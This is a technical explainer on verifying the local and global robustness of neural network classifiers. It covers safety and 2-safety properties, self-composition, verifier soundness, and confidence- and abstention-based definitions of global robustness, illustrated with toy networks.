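# Local and Global Robustness of Neural Networks as Safety and 2-Safety Properties

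## Classifiers, perturbations and the vocabulary of verification

A neural network classifier is robust when small changes to an input do not change its output. It is locally robust at a fixed input if every input within some distance ε of that input gets the same label. It is globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, get compatible labels. Computer scientists distinguish the two properties formally by the number of runs of the network needed to refute them, which is one for local robustness and two for global robustness. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) describes local robustness as the dominant notion in verification and adversarial testing. But a deployed classifier receives inputs that nobody chose in advance, and a local result gives no guarantee about inputs far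 from those checked.

### Scores, margin and confidence

A classifier takes an input vector, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes one score for each class. The label it assigns is the class with the highest score, written as the argmax of the scores. Most networks compute the scores in layers. Each unit in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(a) = max(0, a).

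A toy network that sorts two-pixel images into cats, dogs and foxes is enough to show all the quantities involved. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(5x₁ + 5x₂ − 4)

The cat score is h₁, the dog score is h₂ and the fox score is −h₂. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the scores are 2, 1 and −1, and the label is "cat".

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, here 2 − 1 = 1. The confidence is the largest output of the softmax function, which takes scores z₁, …, zₙ and divides each exponential e^zᵢ by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. For the toy input, softmax gives about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the confidence is 0.705. Some papers use "confidence" to mean the margin, but the confidence depends on every score and the margin only on the top two. If the fox score rose from −1 to 1, the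 margin would still be 1 but the confidence would fall to 0.576. The softmax formula also doesn't ensure that the confidence matches how often the network is right.

### Small changes to the input

Calling a perturbation small requires choosing a norm, which is a way to measure its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of (−0.02, +0.06) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.06 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.063. The ball of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs within ε of it. With two pixels, this is a square under ℓ∞ and a disc under ℓ2. The difference between the two norms can grow with the number of coordinates. In an image of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by ε gives an ℓ∞ norm of ε and an ℓ2 norm of 28ε, so a radius means very little unless its norm is also given.

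Moving the toy input from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.54, 0.46) changes each pixel by 0.06. The cat score drops to 0.8 while the dog score stays at 1, so the label becomes "dog". Near the original input both hidden units are positive, so the cat score minus the dog score equals 5x₁ − 15x₂ + 4. Lowering x₁ by ε and raising x₂ by ε reduces this difference by 20ε, so the original margin of 1 falls to zero at ε = 0.05. In ℓ2 distance, the nearest tie is about 0.063 away, at (0.58, 0.46).

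An adversarial example is an input of this sort in a realistic task: a slightly altered natural input that a person would take for the original but the network gets wrong. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. The same year, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image classifiers mislabel pictures through changes too slight to notice, and named the results adversarial examples. The weakness is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to work from 2004 on linear spam filters, which a few well-chosen edits to an email could defeat.

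Random perturbations rarely produce such inputs. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small digit classifier's accuracy to zero with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise about 1.7 times as strong caused no errors in the same network, and noise about five times as strong made it mislabel only 5% of the images. Testing random perturbations therefore gives little information about the worst one, and a failed attack does not prove that no such input exists.

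### What a verifier establishes

Verification aims for a proof instead. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification, consisting of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which each problem also has a time limit. A typical problem consists of a digit classifier, an image and a radius. A verifier may prove the specification, produce a counterexample, or do neither before time runs out. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

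That lopsided penalty reflects how much verification researchers value soundness. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can decide every case given enough time. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. An attack tool that declared a network robust whenever it found no adversarial example would be unsound.

Interval arithmetic is among the fastest sound verification methods, but it is incomplete. It takes the range of each input and computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. For the toy network with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, the cat score is at least 1.4, the dog score is at most 1.3 and the fox score stays negative, which proves that the label is "cat" throughout the square. At radius 0.04, the lower bound for cat is 1.2 and the upper bound for dog is 1.4. Because these ranges overlap, the method has to return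 "unknown", although the label holds up to radius 0.05. The ranges overlap because interval arithmetic bounds each score separately, even though no single input can produce both the lowest cat score, which needs a low x₁, and the highest dog score, which needs a high x₁.

If we split the range of x₁ into four equal strips and repeat the calculation on each, the cat score comes out ahead in all four, which verifies robustness at radius 0.04. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe the general method, branch and bound, which keeps dividing the problem until a fast sound method can handle every piece. The number of pieces can grow very large, though. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known complete method can take time exponential in the size of the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues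 (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give NP-completeness as the reason current work concentrates on incomplete methods.

A verifier's soundness normally applies to the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A proof about the mathematical function is useful, but it applies to the deployed system only if the verifier also accounts for that system's arithmetic.

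### Requirements on one run and on several

A run is one evaluation of a network, recorded as an input together with its output. For programs in general, a run is a whole sequence of states. Athavale and colleagues point out that a deterministic network's run depends only on the input, so a claim about all runs is a claim about all inputs.

A safety property is a requirement of the form "no run does X". Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a program that must not write to the network after reading from a file. For a classifier, the requirement could be that its confidence never falls below some threshold. One bad run is enough to show that a system violates a safety property, whatever the system does on other runs.

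Plenty of sensible requirements do not have this form. Suppose a payroll program reads a public number and a secret salary, and prints a result that anyone may see:

```
out = 2 × pub
if salary > 50000 then out = out + 1
```

The security requirement, called noninterference, is that the public output must not depend on the secret. This program violates it. With pub = 3, it prints 6 for a salary of 40,000 and 7 for a salary of 60,000, so the last digit reveals which side of the threshold the salary is on.

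Neither run reveals the leak on its own. A harmless program that always printed 2 × pub would produce the first, and another harmless program that always printed 2 × pub + 1 would produce the second. Every run of the leaky program is also a run of one of these two, so any rule about single runs that accepts both harmless programs must also accept the leaky one. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs with the same public input, different secrets and different outputs.

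Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on a system's whole set of runs. A safety property is a set of allowed runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of runs, so whether one run is acceptable may depend on which others the system has. They call a hyperproperty k-safe if at most k runs are enough to show any violation. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1, and noninterference for the payroll program is 2-safe. If a system splits a secret into five shares and must never reveal all of them across its runs, it may take five runs to show a violation. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is not k-safe for any k, because enough fast runs could offset any finite number of slow ones.

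Terauchi and Aiken (2005) used the term 2-safety before the general theory existed, in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem*, for properties that two finite runs can refute. Clarkson and Schneider note that this definition covers only deterministic programs and ignores runs that never end. Neither restriction matters for an ordinary feedforward network, which as a mathematical function always terminates and gives the same output for the same input.

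Tools that check safety properties look at one run at a time, so 2-safety might seem to call for a new kind of tool. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, found a way round this for noninterference. They put the program together with a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name:

```
out  = 2 × pub
if salary  > 50000 then out  = out  + 1
out' = 2 × pub'
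if salary' > 50000 then out' = out' + 1
```

One run of this longer program contains two runs of the original. The requirement is now that if pub = pub' at the start, then out = out' at the end, whatever the two salaries are. This is an ordinary safety property, so a single run is enough to refute it, such as the one that starts with pub = pub' = 3, salary = 40,000 and salary' = 60,000 and ends with outputs 6 and 7. A checker with no built-in support for secrets or pairs of runs can find this run.

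Terauchi and Aiken showed that self-composition works for every 2-safety property. Clarkson and Schneider then proved the general case, that any k-safety requirement on a system holds exactly when a corresponding safety property holds for k copies of the system running side by side. Two copies of a neural network can be joined in the same way into a system that maps a pair of inputs to a pair of outputs. This makes verification harder, because the joined system has twice as many inputs and units, and the verifier has to cover every pair of inputs to which the requirement applies. The standard tools have been slow to support such properties. VNN-LIB, the specification language of the annual competition, could not express a property involving several applications of the same network until version 2.0, which according to Ladner and colleagues came out in 2026.

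## Local robustness as a property of single runs, global robustness as a property of pairs

Let F(x) be the label that a network assigns to the input x, and let ‖x − x′‖ be the distance between inputs x and x′ in the chosen norm. Athavale and colleagues define plain local and global robustness as follows.

F is locally robust at x₀ if, for all x′: ‖x₀ − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x₀).

F is globally robust if, for all x and all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′).

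Local and global robustness differ only in their quantifiers. In local robustness, x₀ is fixed before the check begins and only x′ varies, whereas in global robustness both x and x′ range over the whole domain.

### A classifier with one input

Suppose a network takes an engine temperature x between 0 and 100 degrees and labels it "normal" or "hot". The normal score is always 0, the hot score is x − 70, and a tie counts as hot, so the label is "hot" from 70 degrees up. Let the radius be 2 degrees.

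Local robustness at x₀ = 50 concerns the readings from 48 to 52. All of them get the label "normal", so the network is locally robust there. At x₀ = 69, the range is 67 to 71, and the reading 70.5 is a counterexample because it gets the label "hot". The check fails for every x₀ from 68 up to just below 72 and succeeds everywhere else, which is 96 of the 100 degrees.

A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of readings, such as 69.5 and 70.5, that are one degree apart and get different labels. Neither reading is a counterexample by itself, because one globally robust network could label 69.5 "normal" and another could label 70.5 "hot". Shrinking the radius doesn't eliminate counterexamples, since 70 − ε and 70 get different labels for every positive ε. The same is true at any decision boundary, which is why Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call the plain global definition unsatisfiable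 for any non-trivial classifier in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*.

### Why no rule about single runs is enough

No rule about individual runs can pick out exactly the globally robust networks. A short proof shows this using Clarkson and Schneider's idea of a property as a set of allowed runs.

There is no set P of allowed runs such that a network is globally robust exactly when all its runs are in P. Suppose there were. A network that labels every reading "normal" is globally robust at any radius because its outputs never differ, so P would have to contain the run (x, normal) for every x. A network that labels every reading "hot" is globally robust for the same reason, so P would also have to contain (x, hot) for every x. P would then contain every possible run, including all the runs of the network with the threshold at 70, even though that network isn't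 globally robust.

The two constant networks serve the same purpose here as the two harmless payroll programs did for noninterference. They are useless as classifiers but satisfy the definition, so accuracy has to be a separate requirement.

The same argument applies to a weaker single-run test, one that every globally robust network must pass but some fragile networks may pass too. The constant networks must still pass, so the test has to allow every run. It therefore accepts every network, even one that switches labels every hundredth of a degree.

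Two runs are always enough to show a violation of global robustness. For example, any network with the runs (69.5, normal) and (70.5, hot) violates global robustness at radius 2, whatever it does on other inputs. Global robustness is therefore a 2-safety property. In practice, as Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, when the input is arbitrary, a verifier can't detect a violation from the output for that input alone and has to find a second input nearby with a different class.

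### Where the reference label comes from

The condition F(x′) = F(x₀) also compares two runs, and the constant networks again show that no single-run rule can express it. Both are locally robust at 69, so a single-run rule would have to allow both labels everywhere between 67 and 71. It would then accept the network with the threshold at 70, which is not locally robust at 69. Refuting local robustness at a fixed input therefore also takes two runs, if it is taken literally as a condition that any network might or might not meet.

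Athavale and colleagues nevertheless class local robustness as a safety property, as does most of the literature. This is correct once the reference label is fixed. If we know that the label at 69 should be "normal", the requirement becomes "every reading from 67 to 71 gets the label normal". The single run (70.5, hot) now violates it, and the network that always outputs "hot" no longer passes. Boetius and Leue likewise explain that the fixed input has a known class, so one execution is enough to judge any x′ near it.

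The reference label can come from the dataset, which records the true label of x₀, or from evaluating the network once at x₀. Either way, the result is an ordinary safety property, but the two properties aren't the same. Suppose that the engine is really hot only from 75 degrees up, so the network's threshold is five degrees too low. With a radius of 2, the results are:

| Reading x₀ | True label | Network's label | Labels within 2 degrees | All match the network's label? | All match the true label? |
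|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | normal | normal | normal | yes | yes |
| 69 | normal | normal | both | no | no |
| 73 | normal | hot | hot | yes | no |
| 90 | hot | hot | hot | yes | yes |

At 73 degrees the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball, so it satisfies the plain definition of local robustness but not the version based on the true label. In general, the network agrees with the true label throughout the ball exactly when it is locally robust and correct at x₀, because x₀ is in the ball.

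Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) argue in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* for using the network's own output, rather than the true label, when robustness is a training goal. Their training objective has one weight for accuracy and another for robustness. If the robustness term uses the true label, a network whose output is stable but wrong is penalized for robustness as well as accuracy, so the weights no longer control the two separately. The true label does have the practical advantage of staying the same when engineers retrain the network, whereas they would have to re-evaluate the network's own label after every update.

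True labels can also produce a requirement that no network could meet. Suppose the dataset contains a reading of 74 labelled "normal" and a reading of 76 labelled "hot". With a radius of 2, a reading of 75 has to get both labels. Casadio and colleagues warn that data points close to a decision boundary may lead to such logically inconsistent specifications. Local robustness relative to the network's own labels can always be satisfied, for example by a constant network.

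### From a list of inputs to the whole domain

In practice, people check local robustness at many inputs. Suppose a tester evaluates the temperature network once at each of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 90 and 100 degrees to fix nine reference labels, then checks local robustness at those readings. A run is bad if its input lies within 2 degrees of a listed reading and its label differs from that reading's reference label. A single bad run shows that the network is not robust at every listed reading, so robustness across the list is a safety property, and it would still be one if the list had a million inputs.

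The temperature network passes all nine checks. So does a faulty version that also outputs "hot" between 44.9 and 45.1 degrees, because the checks cover only 34 of the 100 degrees. With images, the uncovered share is much larger. For greyscale images of 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, even 60,000 balls of ℓ∞ radius 0.1 would fill less than one part in 10⁵⁴³ of the space. Most of that space is visual noise that no camera would record, so the fraction exaggerates the practical problem. But it does mean that adding more local checks won't establish robustness over the whole domain.

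Putting "for all x" in front of the definition of local robustness gives exactly the definition of global robustness, and Athavale and colleagues explain global robustness this way. Fixing the labels in advance then no longer works. For nine readings, nine evaluations provide all the reference labels, and only single runs remain to be checked. For every reading between 0 and 100, the reference labels are the network's entire behaviour, so each run is both a reference for its neighbours and something to check against them.

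An outside authority could in principle provide the true label for every temperature, and the requirement would again concern single runs. The run (74.5, normal) would be bad because the true label of 75 degrees, which is within the radius, is hot. The run (74.5, hot) would also be bad, because the true label of 74.5 degrees is normal. Every network would therefore fail, even a perfectly accurate one.

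### How the definitions developed

Both terms appear in *Reluplex* (2017), in which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier of the same name. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype uses 45 small networks to choose between turning left, turning right and carrying on. For local robustness, the paper uses the plain definition with the network's own label. The researchers tested five arbitrary inputs to one of the networks at five radii. For the first input, the verifier found a counterexample at radius 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025, so the largest safe radius lies between the two.

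The paper's definition of global robustness covers all inputs but differs from the plain definition given above. It uses self-composition to compare two inputs within the radius of each other, and requires each output score to differ between them by at most a set amount, here called δ. (The paper swaps the Greek letters for the radius and this amount.) The global definition therefore compares scores, rather than labels as the local one does.

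In the temperature network, two readings within 2 degrees of each other have hot scores that differ by at most 2 and equal normal scores. The network therefore satisfies the score-based global definition with δ = 3, although it fails the label-based one at every positive radius. The score-based definition ensures that nearby readings have close scores, but it still allows the label to change between 69.5 and 70.5.

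Later that year, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, explained why they preferred scores. They objected that the local, label-based definition gives no guarantees for unchecked inputs and needs a separate radius for each input, because an input deep inside a class should tolerate larger changes than one near a boundary. Their global definition uses a single radius and a single δ for a whole region of inputs, and near a boundary it requires similar scores instead of identical labels.

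They could verify it only for networks with a few dozen nodes, compared with several hundred for local robustness. So for the time being they recommended a hybrid, which fixes x₀ and requires that, for every input within the radius, each score stay within δ of its value at x₀. In a trial on five inputs to an ACAS Xu network, with radius 0.018, three inputs passed at δ = 0.01, four at 0.02 and all five at 0.03. They left open how to choose the inputs, the radius and δ.

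The hybrid shows that the number of runs needed to refute a robustness requirement does not depend on whether the requirement compares labels or scores. Evaluating the network at x₀ fixes the reference scores, so one run with a score too far from them refutes the requirement. If both inputs are free, refuting it takes two runs.

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) connected these definitions to the theory of hyperproperties. The paper surveyed the properties that researchers had tried to verify and sorted them by the number of runs involved. In this classification, robustness at a fixed input is a property of single runs, while robustness for all inputs is a 2-safety property. Monotonicity is also in the 2-safety group. For example, if a loan applicant is accepted, an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income should not be refused.

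The survey by Seshia and colleagues gives two formulas for global robustness. One puts "for all x" in front of the local definition, and the other requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs, without defining "similar". The survey presents them as alternative formulations, but they are not always equivalent. In its local definition, an attack may count as successful if it produces any label other than the correct one. With that choice, the "for all x" formula requires every input near x to receive x's correct label, for every x. A single run can refute this requirement, and it fails at the true boundary between classes. Only the formula about pairs then fits the survey's classification of global robustness as a 2-safety property. The survey also remarks that 2-safety properties are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties, which has proved optimistic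 for neural networks.

Casadio and colleagues compared four definitions, all centred on a point in the dataset. Classification robustness requires every input within the radius to get the true label. Strong classification robustness requires the probability of the true class to stay above a threshold, such as 0.52. Standard robustness requires the network's outputs to stay within δ of its outputs at the data point, much like Katz and colleagues' hybrid. Lipschitz robustness requires the change in output to be at most L times the change in input.

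Casadio and colleagues illustrate the difference between labels and scores with an ambiguous handwritten digit to which a network assigns a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small perturbation raises this to 91%, the label stays the same, so classification robustness holds, but the output changes a lot and standard robustness may fail. If the perturbation lowers it to 49% and the label becomes 9, classification robustness fails although the output barely changes. They consider standard robustness right in both cases. That is reasonable if the probabilities are used in a further calculation, but less so if the system acts on the label alone.

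The definitions also gave very different results in their experiments. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and ran a verifier on 200 test images with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. After ordinary training, 1.5% of the images satisfied classification robustness. For a network trained with a Lipschitz penalty, 34% satisfied classification robustness, 100% standard robustness and none Lipschitz robustness. The choice of constants explains part of this spread. Standard robustness allowed the outputs to move by 10, which can be enough to swap the top two classes. Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 allowed them to move by at most 1 at the edge of the ball, and by less for inputs nearer the centre.

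Casadio and colleagues mark standard and Lipschitz robustness as "globally desirable", but not the two classification versions. They mean that limiting output changes makes sense for all realistic inputs, including those near a decision boundary, whereas forbidding label changes does not. This use of "global" differs from the definition about pairs. They approximate the realistic inputs by the balls around the training data and measure success by the share of data points that pass, so the result is still a list of local checks.

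"Global robustness" has other meanings too. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) includes among its definitions statistics of the local robustness radius over a set of test inputs, and concludes that the field still needs a precise definition. Such statistics describe the test inputs and give no bound for other inputs. In the faulty temperature classifier, the smallest radius among the nine listed readings is about 4.9 degrees, but the radius at 45 degrees, which isn't on the list, is about 0.1 degrees.

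## Why global robustness must exempt inputs near a decision boundary

Like the temperature network, any classifier that uses at least two labels over a continuous range of inputs fails the plain definition of global robustness. The proof also shows which inputs the definition must exempt.

### The chain argument

Suppose F satisfies the plain definition at radius ε on a domain that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Take any two inputs a and b, and divide the line between them into n equal steps, each no longer than ε. The end points of the steps form a chain x₀, x₁, …, xₙ from a to b. Consecutive points in the chain lie within ε of each other, so F(x₀) = F(x₁) = … = F(xₙ), and therefore F(a) = F(b). Since a and b could be any two inputs, F gives the same label everywhere.

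At a radius of 2 degrees, it takes 35 steps to get from 20 degrees to 90. Chains between images can be much shorter. Any two greyscale images with brightness from 0 to 1 are at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so at radius 0.1, ten steps are enough to fade a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. A network that labels both photographs correctly must change its label in at least one step, and the two images at the ends of that step violate global robustness.

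Chains from a can reach every input even if the domain doesn't contain straight lines, as long as it is connected, which means roughly that it is all in one piece. If some inputs were out of reach, each would be more than ε away from every reachable input, because otherwise one more step would reach it. The domain would then consist of two pieces with a gap between them, which a connected domain cannot have.

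Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result for real-valued features by locating the point on the line where the label changes. Their example, a linear classifier fitted to five numbers, switches class at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so the classifier is locally robust at all five training points for any radius below 0.0054, but it is not globally robust at any radius. They conclude that certifying robustness is futile and that verifiers are wrong whenever they declare a classifier locally robust. That is true if "locally robust" means robust at every input, but a proof of robustness at 0.7 remains correct even though the classifier is not robust at 0.6946.

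### Domains with gaps

The label has to stay constant only along chains. If the domain consists of pieces more than ε apart, no chain connects them, and each piece can have its own label. Suppose the temperature sensor could report only readings of at most 68 degrees or at least 72. The network with the threshold at 70 would then satisfy the plain definition at radius 2, but it would still fail at radius 4, because a single step from 68 to 72 would cross the gap.

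Digital inputs also have gaps between them, but these are less useful. An 8-bit pixel has 256 brightness levels, 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. At any radius below 1/255, no two different images are neighbours, so every classifier is globally robust, even one that assigns labels at random. At a radius of 1/255 or more, a chain of neighbouring images can change one brightness level at a time, so the argument applies again.

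Categorical features, such as a person's marital status, have no values in between. A common distance for them is the number of features that differ. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that a radius below 1 then allows no change at all, while at a radius of 1 or more a chain can change one feature at a time, so every classifier with two labels is not globally robust. They confirmed this on binarized neural networks, finding counterexamples at radius 1 in all their experiments. The result assumes that every combination of values is a possible input. If the domain excludes some combinations, such as a six-year-old who is retired, a chain that has to pass through them does not rule out global robustness.

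### Abstention

For a domain without gaps, one remedy is to let the system refuse to answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a label ⊥ for this purpose. They treat two labels as compatible, written here as c₁ ~ c₂, if the labels are equal or at least one of them is ⊥. Their definition replaces equality with compatibility:

For all x and all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) ~ F(x′).

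The chain argument no longer works, because compatibility is not transitive. "Normal" is compatible with ⊥, and ⊥ is compatible with "hot", but "normal" is not compatible with "hot". If the temperature network returns "normal" below 69 degrees, ⊥ from 69 up to but not including 71, and "hot" from 71 up, it is globally robust at radius 2.

The system gives no answer in a strip at least ε wide wherever two labels would otherwise meet, so a person or a backup system has to take over there. An attacker can exploit this strip to force a refusal, for example by raising a reading from 68.9 to 69 degrees, and the definition permits this. The definition also permits a system that refuses every input, so it is only useful together with a measure of how many inputs get a correct answer. Leino and colleagues hope that training will push the refusals onto unrealistic inputs. Their networks decide when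 to abstain by using a bound on the Lipschitz constant, which they prove is sufficient to satisfy the definition.

A system may not need to refuse inputs near the boundary between leopard and jaguar, since confusing the two matters less than some other mistakes. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) allows the regions of related classes to border each other without a refusal region between them. Under relaxed top-K robustness, the system may answer with a set of up to K labels, provided that the same labels score highest throughout the ball. The toy network from earlier, which sorts images into cats, dogs and foxes, is not locally robust at (0.6, 0.4) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, because "cat" can become "dog". But fox has the lowest score everywhere in that square, so the system can safely answer "cat or dog".

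Leino and Fredrikson count an input as robust if, for some k up to K, the set of its top k labels stays the same. They let k vary because an input's second and third labels can swap even when its top label is clear, so requiring the top two to stay the same would not be a relaxation. Their other variant, affinity robustness, lets the designer list which classes may appear together, such as highways and pastures in satellite images.

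### Requiring one confident input

The label ⊥ changes what the system outputs. In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues leave the output alone and use the network's confidence to decide which pairs have to agree. With conf(x) for the confidence at x and τ for a threshold, their property is:

For all x and all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ together imply F(x) = F(x′).

The definition is asymmetric because its confidence condition applies only to x. Since x and x′ both range over the whole domain, two neighbours must agree if either is confident, so every input with confidence above τ must be locally robust. Athavale and colleagues argue that labels must be allowed to change somewhere, since otherwise only constant networks would satisfy the definition, and that confident answers are the ones that should withstand an attack.

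This exempts every decision boundary as long as τ is at least 0.5. At a boundary the two highest scores are equal, so neither class can have a probability above 0.5. Because the network's outputs vary continuously, a threshold above 0.5 also exempts a strip of unconfident inputs on both sides of the boundary. The strip's width depends on the network, and the property fails if the strip is too narrow for the chosen radius.

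Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use the margin in place of the softmax confidence. For perturbations within a radius, and with m as the threshold, their condition becomes:

For all x and all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and margin(x) ≥ m together imply F(x) = F(x′).

The margin is zero at a decision boundary, so any positive threshold m exempts inputs there. The definition applies to one class at a time and also covers changes that a radius describes badly, such as shifting or brightening an image. In a targeted version, the designer forbids a particular label, such as truck, so the classification of a dog image may change to cat but not to truck.

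Raising the threshold makes the property easier to satisfy but protects fewer inputs, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the lowest threshold that works. In one experiment, they blackened a 3×3 square at the centre of handwritten digits and asked how large the margin for "2" had to be to guarantee that the square could not change the answer to "3". Sampling images gave an estimate about a third of the true minimum, so the square could still change some answers whose margins exceeded the estimate.

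If one class has a probability above the confidence threshold τ, the others have a combined probability of less than 1 − τ, so the margin is greater than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). A network that is robust at that margin is therefore robust at confidence τ. With two classes the conditions are equivalent, but with more classes the margin condition covers more inputs. For example, the scores ln 3 and 0 give a confidence of 0.75, while the scores ln 3, 0 and 0 have the same margin but a confidence of 0.6.

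### Requiring two confident inputs

By 2026 Athavale and colleagues considered the asymmetric property stricter than many applications need. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. The asymmetric property counts this as a violation. But if the system discards every answer below 80%, nobody will act on the wrong label. Their symmetric property therefore applies only if both inputs are confident:

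For all x and all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ together imply F(x) = F(x′).

This is the abstention-based definition applied to a system that returns ⊥ whenever its confidence is τ or less.

A network with a single input x and the scores x and 0 illustrates the difference between the symmetric and asymmetric properties. Its label is the first class if x is at least 0, and the second class otherwise. With τ = 0.75, an input is confident when |x| is at least ln 3, or about 1.10, because e^x/(e^x + 1) equals 0.75 when e^x = 3. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least 2 ln 3, or about 2.20, apart. The symmetric property applies only when both inputs are confident, so it holds at a radius of 1.5. The asymmetric property applies even when only one is confident, and it fails for the inputs 1.1 and −0.4. These are exactly 1.5 apart and have different labels,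 and the confidence is just over 0.75 at 1.1 but only about 0.60 at −0.4.

In this network the asymmetric property holds up to a radius of 1.10 and the symmetric one up to 2.20. The factor of two arises because, as Leino and colleagues prove, two inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart if the classifier is locally robust at both with radius ε. Otherwise their midpoint would need both labels. On a domain that contains the lines between its inputs, the asymmetric property at radius ε therefore implies the symmetric one at radius 2ε, with the same threshold. The converse fails because the boundary may lie much closer to one confident region than to the other.

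The choice between the symmetric and asymmetric properties depends on whether the system discards unconfident answers. If it does, the symmetric property is enough to ensure that no small change turns one accepted label into another. If the system acts on every label, it will act on the 60% cat, and only the asymmetric property guarantees that the label stays "dog". Neither property prevents an attacker from lowering the confidence until the system discards a correct answer.

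### Whether confidence is a fair exemption

A safety guarantee based on confidence can still help against adversarial examples, even though neural networks can be confidently wrong. If a small perturbation turns one confident answer into a different confident answer, both properties count it as a violation. An overconfident network has only narrow strips of low confidence around its decision boundaries, so it is more likely to fail verification.

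Confident errors can still pass if they are stable. For example, the temperature network gives a wrong answer at 73 degrees with a confidence of about 95%. With τ = 0.9, every confident reading is at least 2.19 degrees from the nearest reading with the other label, so the network satisfies both properties at radius 2. The exemption isn't the reason this error passes, since plain local robustness accepts it too.

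Underconfidence is a harder problem. A network that is never confident satisfies both properties vacuously, because they exempt every pair of its inputs. Athavale and colleagues (2024) reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that matching confidence to accuracy, known as calibration, is a separate field of research. This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend on calibration, which the verifier doesn't check.

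Multiplying all scores by a constant can greatly change the largest radius. The three classifiers below take inputs from −10 to 10 and agree on the label of every input, but their largest radii at τ = 0.75 are very different.

| Scores | Confident inputs | Largest radius, asymmetric | Largest radius, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x and 0 | beyond ±0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| x and 0 | beyond ±1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
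| x/10 and 0 | none | no limit | no limit |

The last classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.73, so its unlimited radius is meaningless. A result for a confidence threshold is therefore informative only if some inputs exceed the threshold. For the symmetric property, the inputs above the threshold must have at least two different labels between them, because only a pair of confident inputs with different labels can violate the property.

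Vacuous results occur in practice. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports a search for the lowest workable threshold on census data. For the larger perturbations, the search returned thresholds that no valid input could reach in any of the five trained networks.

The 2024 experiments by Athavale and colleagues probably contain another case. They tested a network that rates loan applicants as good or bad risks, found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7, and described the network as globally robust for all input distances at 0.75. If the network is robust at literally every distance, any input classified with confidence above 0.75 would force all other inputs to have the same label. The counterexamples show that the network uses both labels, so it cannot classify any input with confidence above 0.75. This inference holds if the largest distance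 tested, 1.0 per feature, spans the domain.

In 2026 Athavale and colleagues acknowledged the risk and added a quick search for confident inputs. The search found such inputs for every network they tested except the one for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system.

### Bounds on the scores

The score-based definition that Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017 avoids the chain argument without exempting any inputs. For a region D of the input space:

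For all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ δ for every class i, where fᵢ is the score of class i.

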